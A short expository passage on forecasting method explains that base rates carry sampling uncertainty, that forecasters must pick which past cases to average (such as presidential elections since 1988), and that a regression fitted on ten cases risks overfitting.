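A base rate is also uncertain. Twenty wars in 1,000 country-years are compatible with a true rate between 1.3% and 3.1%, even if the country-years are independent. The forecaster also has to choose which past cases to average. The presidential vote has varied less since 1984, so the average of the ten elections from 1988 to 2024 may be a better baseline than the average of all 20. But those ten elections would be a poor basis for a regression, since five predictors would have to explain more than 63% of the variance just to match that average.
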